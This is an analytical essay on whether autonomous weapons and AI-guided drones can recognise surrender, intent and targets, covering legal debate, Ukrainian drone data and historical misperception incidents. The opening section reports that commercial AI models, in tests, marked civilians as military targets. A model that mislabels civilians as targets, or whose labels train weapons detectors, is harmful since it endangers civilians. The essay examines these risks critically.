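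The developers responded mainly by citing their rules. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, which carries Bloomberg's story, quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who called the examples "very clearly" against the company's rules. The spokesperson said today's most advanced systems aren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. The spokesperson also said the tests assessed image recognition, not Claude's part in any real operation, and that more safeguards were coming. OpenAI said it prohibits such uses of its public models and is developing safeguards that cover drones and drone software. Google said its models aren't designed for these purposes and that it bans their use in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. xAI and DeepSeek did not reply. The Pentagon declined to comment on an external report but said it remains committed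 to rigorous verification of intelligence.

Anthropic's point about scope is fair, and Jaff and Ozerov largely concede it. They tested no weapon, the models did not decide on strikes, and the study did not evaluate targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of armed conflict or performance in US military workflows. They had access only to commercial versions of the models, while the Pentagon can use versions made for government, and their experiment left out the legal checks and human reviewers of a real targeting process. Most of the drone scenes were generated images, which may lack cues that real footage has or show them more clearly. Asking a model to mark targets may also prompt it to mark something even when there is nothing to find.

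EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that general-purpose models are also too slow for live targeting and too large for a drone's onboard computer. The more immediate risk, according to UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets*, is that people will use these models to label large amounts of combat video and then train small, fast detectors on the labels. If the large model has marked medics as fighters throughout the footage, the small one will learn to do the same. Its developers would not notice if they tested it against labels from the same source, because those labels would contain the same error.

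### Predicting intention

Intention is not visible, so software has to infer it from what a person has done so far. Most measurements of how well it does this come from research on self-driving cars, where researchers test whether software can predict that a pedestrian is about to step into the road. This is a narrow question, and the outcome is clear within seconds, so researchers can check every prediction.

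In 2019, Rasouli and colleagues at York University in Toronto released PIE, a collection of more than six hours of driving video with 1,842 pedestrians. They had no record of what the pedestrians intended, so they showed clips to hundreds of viewers and asked whether the person intended to cross. Their model agreed with the viewers' judgement 79 percent of the time, which measures how well it imitates human guesses rather than how well it detects pedestrians' actual intentions.

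Two years later, Kotseruba and colleagues compared prediction methods on the simpler question of whether the person crossed. Each model used about half a second of video to predict an event one to two seconds ahead. Their own model, PCPA, was right in 87 percent of cases on PIE. On an older collection, JAAD, it was right in 85 percent of cases when the test included everybody in view, but much of that score came from easy cases, bystanders who were well away from the road and showed no sign of crossing. When the test left them out, PCPA was right in only 58 percent of cases and was no better than chance at ranking people who crossed above people who did not.

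Predictions get worse on new data. Gesnouin and colleagues (2022) trained leading predictors on one collection of videos and tested them on another, and found that they generalised poorly even when they had done well on the one they were trained on. All the videos showed pedestrians on ordinary streets, so the change was far smaller than one from a street to a battlefield.

Hostile intent would be harder for a weapon to recognise than a pedestrian's intent to cross a road. Crossing happens at a kerb, in a predictable direction and within a short time, but hostile intent has no standard form. A man lying face down may be aiming, hiding or dying. Somebody running towards a checkpoint may be attacking it or fleeing from something behind him. In some countries, people fire rifles into the air at weddings. Developers would need many examples of each act labelled with the person's true intention,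 which nobody ever learns for most footage from a war.

### What a surrender recogniser would miss

Suppose that developers nevertheless build software that recognises surrender fairly well. A weapon carries it over an area with 1,000 people, of whom 20 are surrendering. The software recognises 90 percent of those surrendering, so it catches 18 and misses 2. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 980, which is 49 people, and the weapon does not attack them.

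Only 27 percent of the 67 people the software flags are surrendering, so an officer who reviewed the flags might well conclude that it was useless. Overall accuracy is also misleading. The software classifies 949 of every 1,000 people correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would classify 980 correctly while missing everyone who surrendered.

Developers can move the threshold for flagging a person. What they gain depends on how the scores are distributed. This table assumes that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, which fits the figures of 90 and 5 percent:

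| Surrendering people recognised | Missed, of 20 | Others flagged | Others spared, of 980 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10 | 0.2% | 2 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.9% | 18 |
| 90% | 2 | 5% | 49 |
| 95% | 1 | 10% | 98 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 27% | 269 |

Lowering the threshold from the 90 percent setting to the 95 percent setting saves one more surrendering person and spares 49 more people who are not surrendering. Lowering it again, to the 99 percent setting, spares more than 200 people who are not surrendering for each additional surrendering person it saves. The weapon can avoid missing any surrendering person only by sparing everybody.

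Wrongly flagging the others as surrendering does no harm, and may prevent some, if most of them are civilians, whom the weapon must not attack anyway. But if they are enemy soldiers who are still shooting, a commander will be concerned about all 49 errors and tempted to raise the threshold. Raising it to 80 percent reduces the number of enemy soldiers spared by mistake to 18, but doubles the number of surrendering people missed to 4.

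Suppose haze or a steeper camera angle narrows the gap between the two groups' average scores from about 2.9 standard deviations to 2. If the software still flags 5 percent of the others as surrendering, it now recognises only 64 percent of those who surrender and misses 7 of the 20. To miss only 2 again, it would have to flag about 230 others instead of 49.

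## Must an autonomous weapon be able to recognise surrender?

No treaty requires a weapon to recognise surrender, because the law of war places its duties on people. It forbids soldiers and commanders to attack anyone who has surrendered, so the person who launches an autonomous weapon or the weapon's software has to check for surrender before a strike. Lawyers and philosophers disagree mainly about when a check at launch is enough.

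### Article 41 and the signs of surrender

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". This covers people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the rule customary law, which binds all states.

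Article 41 also protects anyone who, in the circumstances, "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so a soldier who never looked can still breach it. But Umbrello and Wood point out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that the breach is a war crime only if the attacker knew of the victim's status. A weapon that overlooks a surrender could therefore cause a breach for which nobody is criminally liable.

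*The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) quotes the treaty's official commentary on the usual signs of surrender. A soldier lays down his arms and raises his hands, or stops firing, waves a white flag and leaves his shelter with his hands up. An aircrew waggles the aircraft's wings, and a ship stops firing and lowers its flag. There is no single agreed signal. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk.

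### Sparrow's argument

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) grants that a weapon may be able to identify enemy soldiers, for example by marking every human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar echo typical of a firearm. But the weapon would also have to notice that a soldier had dropped his rifle, left cover and raised his hands. The method in Sparrow's example would still mark a man who had just laid his rifle at his feet, because he would be within half a metre of it.

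The signs also vary between countries and types of unit. Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender means recognising a complicated intention. The soldier must intend to stop fighting, to show the enemy this, and to make it so plain that the enemy could not reasonably overlook it.

Soldiers sometimes feign surrender in order to attack. The law forbids this as perfidy, but a weapon that stopped for every pair of raised hands would encourage it. Soldiers could surrender whenever the weapon appeared and resume fighting when it left. Some would be doing so legitimately, because a drone cannot take prisoners and, in Sparrow's view, soldiers whom nobody collects may take up arms again after a reasonable time. He warns that it would be disastrous if armies therefore came to suspect every surrender to a machine.

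Sparrow considers three possible standards for how reliably an autonomous weapon must recognise surrender: as well as soldiers actually do, as well as soldiers do when they make every reasonable effort, and almost perfectly. He does not choose between them, but in 2015 he thought that autonomous weapons might not meet even the first for some time.

### Permission, beacons and restricted domains

A human controller, who is better able to recognise surrender, could approve each attack, but the weapon would then need a working radio link and would no longer be autonomous. Designers could instead let the weapon attack only soldiers who are firing, since they have plainly not surrendered. But enemy troops would soon learn to hold their fire when it was near, which is legal, and the weapon would be useless against troops on the move.

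Another proposal is a surrender beacon, a radio transmitter with an internationally agreed signal. Sparrow thinks ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles could plausibly carry one, but not every infantryman, and certainly not every insurgent. The weapon would also still have to recognise raised hands and white flags unless the beacon became the only valid way to surrender to a machine, and under that rule a soldier whose beacon was lost or broken could not surrender.

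He is more hopeful about restricting autonomous weapons to kinds of warfare in which surrender is rare or easy to see. A surrendering tank crew typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the vehicle. A submarine surfaces and its crew comes out on deck, so a mine that attacks only submerged submarines, like the American CAPTOR, is very unlikely to hit one that has surrendered. But these restrictions rule out using autonomous weapons in infantry fighting in towns and jungles, where surrender is hardest to recognise.

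### The time between launch and impact

If a weapon can't recognise surrender, the person launching it can still check the target first, but the target may surrender afterwards. Sparrow describes a weapon as being on a "tight leash" if it flies quickly to one of a few targets already under observation. He compares it to a torpedo, which can run for up to 40 minutes. If the ship surrenders after launch, he considers its destruction a tragedy but not a crime. Terminal guidance usually leaves much less time for an unnoticed surrender. A drone that steers itself over the last 500 metres at 20 metres per second does so for 25 seconds.

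A weapon on a "long leash" searches a wide area for hours or months and may strike targets that nobody had seen at launch. Suppose, as an invented example, that each enemy unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of surrendering in any given hour, and that it takes 12 hours to collect those who do. If a weapon takes ten minutes to reach a unit that was fighting at launch, the chance that the unit has surrendered by then is about 1 in 6,000. If a weapon roams for days, about 1 in 84 of the units it meets will have surrendered, roughly 70 times as many. The risk per strike levels off because prisoners leave the battlefield, but the total risk grows with the number of strikes the weapon can make.

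One could accept giving the weapon more autonomy if the overall risk were low enough. Sparrow gives two reasons for doubt. The duty to take precautions may be owed to each person about to be attacked, in which case a low average risk does not satisfy it. Article 40 of Additional Protocol I also forbids ordering that there be no survivors. Sending out a weapon knowing that it will not respond to surrender is different from giving that order, but it still fails to protect the opportunity to surrender. Anti-tank mines complicate the argument because they are legal even though they cannot recognise surrender. Sparrow says he remains undecided.

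### People who cannot fight back

Some people are out of the fight without making a gesture of surrender. Umbrello and Wood concentrate on those who are in the enemy's power. They imagine a tank brigade in the 1991 Gulf War that meets an Iraqi platoon in open desert. The Iraqis have rifles, no radio and no way to damage a tank. They haven't surrendered, but Umbrello and Wood argue that the tank crews should treat them as *hors de combat* because they cannot affect the fighting. If American infantry accompany the tanks, the Iraqis become lawful targets again because they can kill some of the infantry.

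On this view, a heavily armoured robot would have to spare many people whom a foot soldier could lawfully shoot. No camera could identify these people, because whether someone must be spared depends on who else is nearby and what each side can do to the other. Umbrello and Wood therefore want commanders to be able to change a weapon's targeting rules as the situation changes.

This is an unusually broad reading of Article 41. Armies lawfully bomb soldiers who have no defence against aircraft, and Umbrello and Wood concede that they have no direct answer to the example of a supply train far behind the front. Nathan Wood has since moved away from this reading. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), he calls the idea that every defenceless enemy is protected "arguably incorrect", since an enemy who is neither captured nor incapacitated can still choose to fight. Even on the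 narrow reading, recognising a list of surrender gestures is not enough, because Article 41 also protects unconscious soldiers, who cannot make them.

### Does the law require mind-reading?

Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, replies to Sparrow that Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so protection depends on conduct. A soldier who wants to surrender but keeps shooting is a lawful target, but one who raises his hands is protected, even if the enemy suspects a trick, until he does something hostile such as reaching for his rifle. Fake surrender has fooled human soldiers for centuries, and a machine with no fear of death could wait longer before firing.

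This is a good answer to the claim that a weapon must read minds, but it doesn't show that a weapon can recognise the conduct that signals surrender. To support his optimism about machine vision, Heller cites software that sorts photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with about 95 percent accuracy, and a security scanner that recognises some types of gun about as accurately. Neither has to interpret the position of a man's arms from above, through smoke. Wood cites South Korean sentry guns that reportedly demand surrender and recognise several signs of it, but he gives no test results, and a gun in a fixed position has an easier task than a moving drone.

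Wood's main argument is that distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at lawful targets, governs attacks rather than weapons. A bomb cannot recognise surrender either, and commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a wounded man screaming and must hold his fire, but a pilot strafing the same trench cannot hear him and is not legally expected to. A weapon with poor perception is therefore lawful on some occasions and unlawful on others.

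Wood illustrates this with a city command post where five to ten civilians work among the soldiers. A bomb would kill everyone inside. An armed autonomous drone would kill all the soldiers and, because it mistakes brooms for rifles, three to five of the civilians. If the bomb would be lawful, he argues, the law requires the commander to use the drone instead, unless he needs it elsewhere.

The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out surrender. The bomb kills everybody at once, but the drone goes from room to room, so soldiers in the last room have time to raise their hands. In a footnote, Wood accepts that a weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy would violate the ban on leaving no survivors. He writes that autonomous weapons therefore arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise who is out of the fight, unless the way they are used makes it unnecessary, as with a single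 strike. By that test, his own drone would need the ability. He and Sparrow are closer than they first appear, since both see much less need for recognition in a quick, single strike than in a long search for targets.

### Do people do any better?

Heller also accuses critics of comparing machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and stays calm. He asks them to imagine a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently watched a friend die. Three well-known cases show how badly people can misread what is in front of them:

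- On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported an aircraft descending towards them, although the ship's own system recorded it climbing. The US Navy's investigation pointed to stress and unconscious distortion of the data.
- On August 29, 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The drone team had followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours and apparently mistook water containers for explosives. The Air Force's inspector general found confirmation bias, the tendency to fit new evidence to an existing belief.
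- On December 15, 2023, Israeli soldiers in Gaza City shot three Israeli hostages who had come out shirtless, one of them carrying a white cloth on a stick. Two died at once. According to the army's inquiry, a commander then ordered his troops to hold fire, but two soldiers did not hear him over the noise of a tank and shot the third.

The Gaza case best supports Heller's argument, because the signs were plain and software that looked for bare chests and white cloths might have detected them. In Kabul, the difficulty was working out who a man was and what he was carrying, which machines also do poorly. On the *Vincennes*, the machine's measurement was right, but the crew misreported it. We cannot estimate from these cases how often soldiers make such errors, because the cases are famous for going wrong, and the surrenders that soldiers accept attract far less attention.

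It also matters which soldiers the machine has to match. Heller holds that it need only comply with the law as well as human soldiers do, and quotes Sparrow as accepting this. But the passage he quotes is about soldiers who make every reasonable effort, a higher standard than average performance. The Israeli army itself said that the shooting of the hostages broke its rules of engagement. A weapon that did no better than the soldiers who shot them would fail that higher standard.

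### One fault in every copy

Suppose soldiers and an autonomous weapon each miss 5 percent of surrenders, or 50 in every 1,000. If the soldiers' errors are independent, they will usually miss between about 36 and 64 in 1,000, spread over many units and situations. Now suppose the weapon recognises every surrender except the 5 percent that happen in falling snow. During a snowstorm, every copy of the weapon will miss every surrender, so nobody it attacks then will be able to surrender.

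The fault could also affect a particular type of person. For example, every copy of the weapon might fail to recognise surrender by men who have lost an arm, even if its average accuracy is high. Enemies could exploit a shared fault too, because a trick that stops one copy would stop the others.

Human errors are not fully independent either, because soldiers in a unit share orders, training and rumours about enemy tricks. Software has the advantage that one correction can reach every copy, but somebody has to notice the fault first, and a weapon operating out of contact may leave no record of the surrender it missed. A commander therefore needs to know the error rate for each kind of weather, viewpoint and way of surrendering, as well as the average.

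### Surrendering to drones in Ukraine

Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to uncrewed machines. In late 2022, the Ukrainian military published instructions for Russian soldiers on how to surrender to a drone. The Wall Street Journal reconstructed one case from May 2023, near Bakhmut, in which a Russian soldier, Ruslan Anitin, made pleading gestures at a drone above his trench. The Ukrainians watching the video decided to spare him, dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and led him to their lines.

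In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had captured Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. By the brigade's account, one robot had blown up at the soldiers' position and another was approaching when the soldiers held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender. Drones then guided them to Ukrainian troops.

The machines' remote operators interpreted the gestures and the cardboard, which is not among the signs in the treaty commentary, and decided not to attack. The cases are good evidence that soldiers can surrender to a machine when somebody is watching through its camera, but they provide no evidence that software could recognise the attempt. They also do not show how often surrender to a drone succeeds, since armies have more reason to publish successful captures than failed ones.

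### The ICRC's proposed prohibition

The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. It argues that when users activate a weapon, they must judge whether every strike it might make will be lawful, wherever and whenever it strikes while active. But a soldier may surrender after the weapon is activated, and its sensors may not reliably distinguish a soldier laying down his rifle from one about to shoulder it. The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations.

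For weapons that target objects, it proposes limits instead. These weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, and only where there are no civilians. The treaty would also limit how long and how widely they operate, and require human supervision where feasible. The proposal is modelled on the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which left anti-vehicle mines legal. In 2023, the ICRC and the UN secretary-general called on states to conclude negotiations by 2026.

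Wood's case-by-case approach would permit some uses that this treaty would forbid, such as a single quick strike on soldiers who were firing moments earlier. The surrender argument for a ban is fairly weak in that case, but much stronger for a weapon that hunts people for hours. A ban would also spare commanders from having to estimate how often the weapon would recognise surrender, which nobody has measured in combat.

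Even so, a ban on targeting people would not remove the problem of surrender, because weapons that target vehicles also kill their crews. If a crew has opened the hatches and is standing on its tank with raised hands, Article 41 protects them, but the tank may still match the weapon's target profile.

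## How have AI-guided drones performed in real weather?

Cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video from the drone's camera, succeed about 10 to 15 percent of the time, according to Ukrainian operators interviewed for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Even highly skilled pilots typically succeed only 30 to 50 percent of the time. The case for machine guidance rests largely on the same report's estimate that autonomous navigation, including software that steers the final approach, raises success from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent.

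### Who supplied the 70 to 80 percent

According to CSIS, interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed with these figures. The figures are an informed estimate, without a count of missions or a record of the weather, and some of the companies sell guidance modules. CSIS also says that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine, but this is probably the same estimate in another form, because a hit takes about eight drones on average at a success rate of 12 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent.

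The size of the gain depends on the pilot. For a skilled one, a rise from 30–50 percent to 70–80 percent is a 1.4- to 2.7-fold improvement. A "hit" is a fairly loose standard. The drone will probably strike the tank or trench, but not necessarily at a weak point, so it may disable a tank without destroying it.

Reported success rates also depend on which missions crews count. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months from late 2024, published his own count in the magazine War on the Rocks. His team hit the intended target in 43 percent of its sorties. When he included requests the team had turned down because of weather, technical faults or jamming, the rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent. This implies that the team turned down roughly 30 to 50 percent of all requests. A success rate that covers only flown missions can therefore look good even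 if fog grounded the drones for half the month.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence wrote in September 2026, in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. This is a count of hits, which would also rise tenfold if the armed forces used ten times as many guided drones with no change in accuracy. The ministry gave no starting number, and it may well have been small. According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year when it made about 2 million drones of all types.

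### Why jamming explains most of the gain

Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut a drone's radio link to its pilot within about 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 15 seconds to cross the last 300 metres, and the pilot can't steer it during that time. Hills and buildings also block the signal. CSIS reports video delays of two to three seconds, in which a truck moving at 15 metres per second travels 30 to 45 metres.

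VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, uses software to get around jamming. The pilot flies to the area, finds the target using an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen, and switches on the lock. The drone then steers itself to the chosen point. If the pilot locks on from a kilometre away, the jammer's range no longer matters much. VGI-9 also has a cruise control, which holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed area. Cruise control doesn't use the camera, yet CSIS credits it with a significant increase in the chance of success, so part of the improvement doesn't come from machine perception.

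Ukraine's National Guard has dealt with jamming in another way, by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Their share of its drones has grown from about a fifth to 70 percent, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*. These percentages are shares of drones used, whereas the similar figures in the CSIS estimate are hit rates. The cable gives the pilot a secure link but does not make the picture any clearer in fog.

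### Fog at the front

In November 2025, videos showed Russian soldiers entering the Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk on motorcycles and in battered cars through thick fog. Ukraine's 7th Rapid Response Corps, which was defending the area, said the Russians were taking advantage of the weather because it hampered drones. Axe (2025) likewise writes in *Fog Can Blind FPV Drones & Jamming Can Ground Them* that poor visibility makes Russian mechanised assaults possible.

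This timing is good evidence that Russian commanders expected fewer drone strikes in fog, and they were well placed to judge. But we can't learn much from it about recognition software, because pilots flew most of the drones by hand.

Operators and observers disagree about how much fog matters. Jajcay writes that wind, rain, snow and fog "all mean a drone cannot fly". Axe calls this an overstatement. He says fog can effectively blind an FPV pilot, but the drone can still strike if ground robots or intercepted radio traffic guide it to within about 50 feet (15 metres) of the target, close enough for the pilot to make out the shape of a vehicle. A drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover that distance in three-quarters of a second.

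According to Axe, new drones with AI-assisted targeting need much less of this help because their software can pick out vehicles in poor visibility. His example is a newly formed drone battalion of Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps. Both accounts may be right, since Jajcay left the front in early 2025 and the Azov strikes came months later with newer drones. But nobody has published a comparison of the same drones with and without the software in the same fog. Units also have much more reason to release footage of hits than misses.

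The contrast law for fog suggests that software could detect objects only modestly farther away than people can. People need a contrast of about 2 percent, while an 8-bit camera can record a difference as small as 0.5 percent against a fairly bright background. Under that law, an object's contrast falls to 0.5 percent only about 35 percent farther away than the point where it falls to 2 percent. If a person can see a vehicle at up to 100 metres, software using the same image might find it at about 135 metres, or somewhat farther if it averages many pixels or frames.

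A better picture could make a larger difference. Many FPV pilots watch low-resolution analogue video, while guidance modules usually take a digital image directly from a camera on the drone. Software could therefore find a vehicle that the pilot has lost in a noisy picture, even though fog limits it as much as it would a person viewing the same clean image. This would explain the Azov results, although the published accounts don't confirm it or rule it out.

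Dense fog also weakens the protection against jamming. With a visibility of 100 metres, a target 300 metres away has less than a hundred-thousandth of its close-up contrast, so neither the pilot nor the software can lock on until the drone is well inside the jammer's range. Guidance is so effective because it locks on early. That may be impossible in fog, so the 70 to 80 percent estimate shouldn't be applied to foggy days. CSIS similarly warns that Ukrainian systems recognise targets at up to 2 km in optimal conditions but at 1 km on average in combat.

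When software finds a target the pilot can't see, the pilot has to trust the software's label, and a civilian van in fog may produce much the same outline as a military one. If the drone attacks without waiting for confirmation, it has moved from terminal guidance towards selecting its own target.

Other claims about guidance in bad weather are harder to assess. RBC-Ukraine reports that automatic guidance helps interceptor drones reach Russian Shahed attack drones despite difficult weather, jamming and human error, but it gives no hit rates. An operator has to lock on first here too, so the software helps the drone stay on a target that somebody has already found. The analyst Rob Lee, cited in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), says that automatic target recognition on Russian drones still makes a significant number of errors, but he doesn't attribute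 them to weather.

### Ice and cold batteries

On the coldest nights, temperatures at the front can drop to about −20 °C, ten degrees below the lower limit that Lee, the Portsmouth researcher, gives for the Mavic 3. A cold lithium battery has higher internal resistance, so its voltage drops more when the motors draw power, and the drone has to land before it has used all the stored energy. If a battery delivers only 60 percent of its usual energy, a drone that normally reaches 10 km will reach about 6 km. Crews can keep batteries warm until launch, but guidance software can't replace the lost energy.

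Propeller icing is often worse a few degrees below zero than in very cold air, which is usually drier. Ice builds up when propellers hit water droplets that are below freezing but still liquid, which are common in fog and drizzle at these milder temperatures. Freezing fog can therefore hide the target and ice up the drone on the same flight.

Drone losses in bad weather are difficult to explain. When the video goes dark, the pilot may not know whether ice covered the lens, the propellers lost lift or a jammer cut the link, and crews rarely recover a drone that came down near the enemy. If a unit records the loss as "weather", that could mean the camera, the propellers or possibly the radio link failed. Even with a large set of mission logs, nobody could calculate the recognition error rate unless the onboard video had also been kept.

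Snow may affect navigation as well as targeting. CSIS reports that some Ukrainian long-range drones navigate by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. Snow can hide field boundaries and minor roads that appear in those images. The report describes no drone getting lost for this reason, but developers would need to test navigation in snow separately from target recognition, because a drone that can recognise its target may still fail to reach it.

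### Retraining for the seasons

Ukrainian developers can retrain their models for winter. CSIS reports that a Ministry of Defence team called Avengers maintains a large collection of labelled battlefield footage, and that its labelling rules cover seasonal variation. Approved companies can ask for footage that matches their own drone's camera and altitude, then train on it inside the ministry's protected system. Developers mostly use small models, which they can update quickly.

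When developers discuss retraining, they mostly talk about adapting to the enemy. They told CSIS that they frequently update their models because Russian forces change their decoys and camouflage. The validation images, which Avengers keeps separate from the training footage, include tanks in different colours, tanks hidden in bushes and tanks under anti-drone nets. CSIS doesn't list snow or fog among these variations and gives no accuracy figures from before and after a change of season. Winter images probably help, but the size of the benefit in Ukraine is unknown.

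Avengers' history is a clearer example of distribution shift. Early in 2022, the team trained models on footage from fixed cameras beside main roads, where Russian columns were passing. When the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine, the team began to receive drone footage instead. The retreat changed the images more than the weather did, because the drone footage had different angles, resolutions and object sizes. The roadside models became less useful, and the team had to change its approach.

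The developers of Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises aircraft and missiles by sound, need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon. Collecting images for a drone may take more or less time. If it also took a week, developers could keep up with a change of season, though not with a single foggy morning, so the drone's software has to be ready for fog in advance.

### Project Convergence, July 2026

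The US Army tested new equipment in extreme heat during Project Convergence Capstone 6, held from July 20 to 29, 2026, at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert. Nearly 10,000 troops from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand took part. Shortly before the exercise began, Lieutenant General Michael McCurry told Breaking Defense (2026) that the temperature there had reached 106 °F (41 °C). Most later accounts give about 43 °C, though Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* (2026) cites a peak of 50.5 °C from The Telegraph.

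The most detailed account of the failures comes from The Wall Street Journal, as retold by the Azerbaijani news site Minval, the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets and Sky News Arabia.

| Equipment | What happened | What failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anduril drone | landed early after overheating | cooling |
| Theiss drone | needed a long charge, then about 10 more minutes to take off | battery, and possibly launch preparation |
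| several drones | lost contact behind ridges | radio link |
| servers | overheated | cooling |
| antennas | worked intermittently until soldiers wrapped them in wet T-shirts | cooling |

Minval links the lost drones to strong wind, which carried them behind the ridges, while Moskovsky Komsomolets treats wind and terrain as separate problems. In both accounts, the operators lost control or contact, and nobody reports that a drone mistook one object for another. Hürriyet Daily News also mentions an unidentified drone that malfunctioned in an early test, but gives no cause.

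Recognition software had little opportunity to fail because, according to Minval, the drones weren't fully autonomous and AI didn't assist their operators. Anduril said its Bolt-M drone was connected to the Army's prototype command network, but none of the soldiers interviewed for DefenseScoop's *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave Desert* (2026) said the drones they tested were on it. An ALTIUS-600 drone was a partial exception. It searched for potential targets before being directed to one, but Hürriyet Daily News doesn't report how many the drone found or missed.

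The heat could still have reduced what the drones detected. Soldiers flew them for no more than half the maximum flight time to save the batteries and avoid losing aircraft. A drone that spends half as long over an area captures fewer views of each vehicle and may search less ground, even if its software works perfectly.

Army officials were much more positive about the command network, declaring it "ready to scale" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* after its desert trial. This need not conflict with the reports of broken equipment, since a network can pass messages reliably even when the drones it serves are grounded with flat batteries. However, the Army was judging its own programme. Brigadier General Shane Taylor told Breaking Defense that the Army had known some of the limits of its commercial equipment beforehand. He also suggested looking for cheap remedies, such as the wet T-shirts,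 before spending four times as much on tougher equipment.

Wet cloth would not help a thermal camera during thermal crossover, when people are about as warm as the sand around them. A useful trial would have been to fly the same drones over the same people during crossover and count how many the software missed.

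## Which incidents in war involved machine misperception, and how good is the evidence?

The two best-documented cases of machine misperception in military use are more than twenty years old. In 1983, a Soviet system raised a false nuclear alarm, and in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Both systems used recognition rules that engineers had written by hand. The public evidence is much weaker for drones that learn from example images. The most prominent case, a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, may not have involved a recognition error.

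### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Soviet early-warning satellites looked for infrared radiation from the exhaust of missiles launched from the United States. The sunlit Earth is a bright, confusing background, so they viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, where a rising missile would appear against dark space.

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the system reported one launch and then four more, and its computer gave the alarm the highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre south of Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to report. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and that he distrusted the system because it had only recently entered service. His colleagues saw no missile in the satellite's visible-light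 picture, and ground radars never detected one.

The accepted explanation is that the sensor picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds. *False Alarm, Nuclear Danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) attributes this to an unusual alignment of the Sun, the satellite and the missile fields. As in the US Air Force's target-recognition test, the system reported high confidence in a wrong answer. The four further "launches" seemed to confirm the first, but all five probably had the same cause.

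The Soviet military investigated in secret. The public learned of the alarm only in the 1990s, when Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, described it in his memoirs. His account and Petrov's agree in outline, and the cloud explanation makes physical sense, but outsiders have not been able to check it against the satellite's data. People also disagree about how close the alarm came to causing a war. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them.

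### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies each one, largely by its speed and flight path. The battery also sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the radio query. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and believed a missile was coming straight at them. They fired, killing both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

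The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004. The inquiry found that the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were much broader than the threat from Iraq required, because they covered the many types in use around the world. The Tornado's descent met those criteria. The inquiry judged that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning the airmen. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew had little access to the wider air picture. Their training had also not prepared them to spot false alarms.

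Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, over Iraq. US Central Command's investigation concluded that the Patriot system had mistaken his aircraft for a ballistic missile. But in *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre writes that the system reported a false track, an object that did not exist, probably because of interference between radars, and that the interceptors then hit the Hornet because it was nearby.

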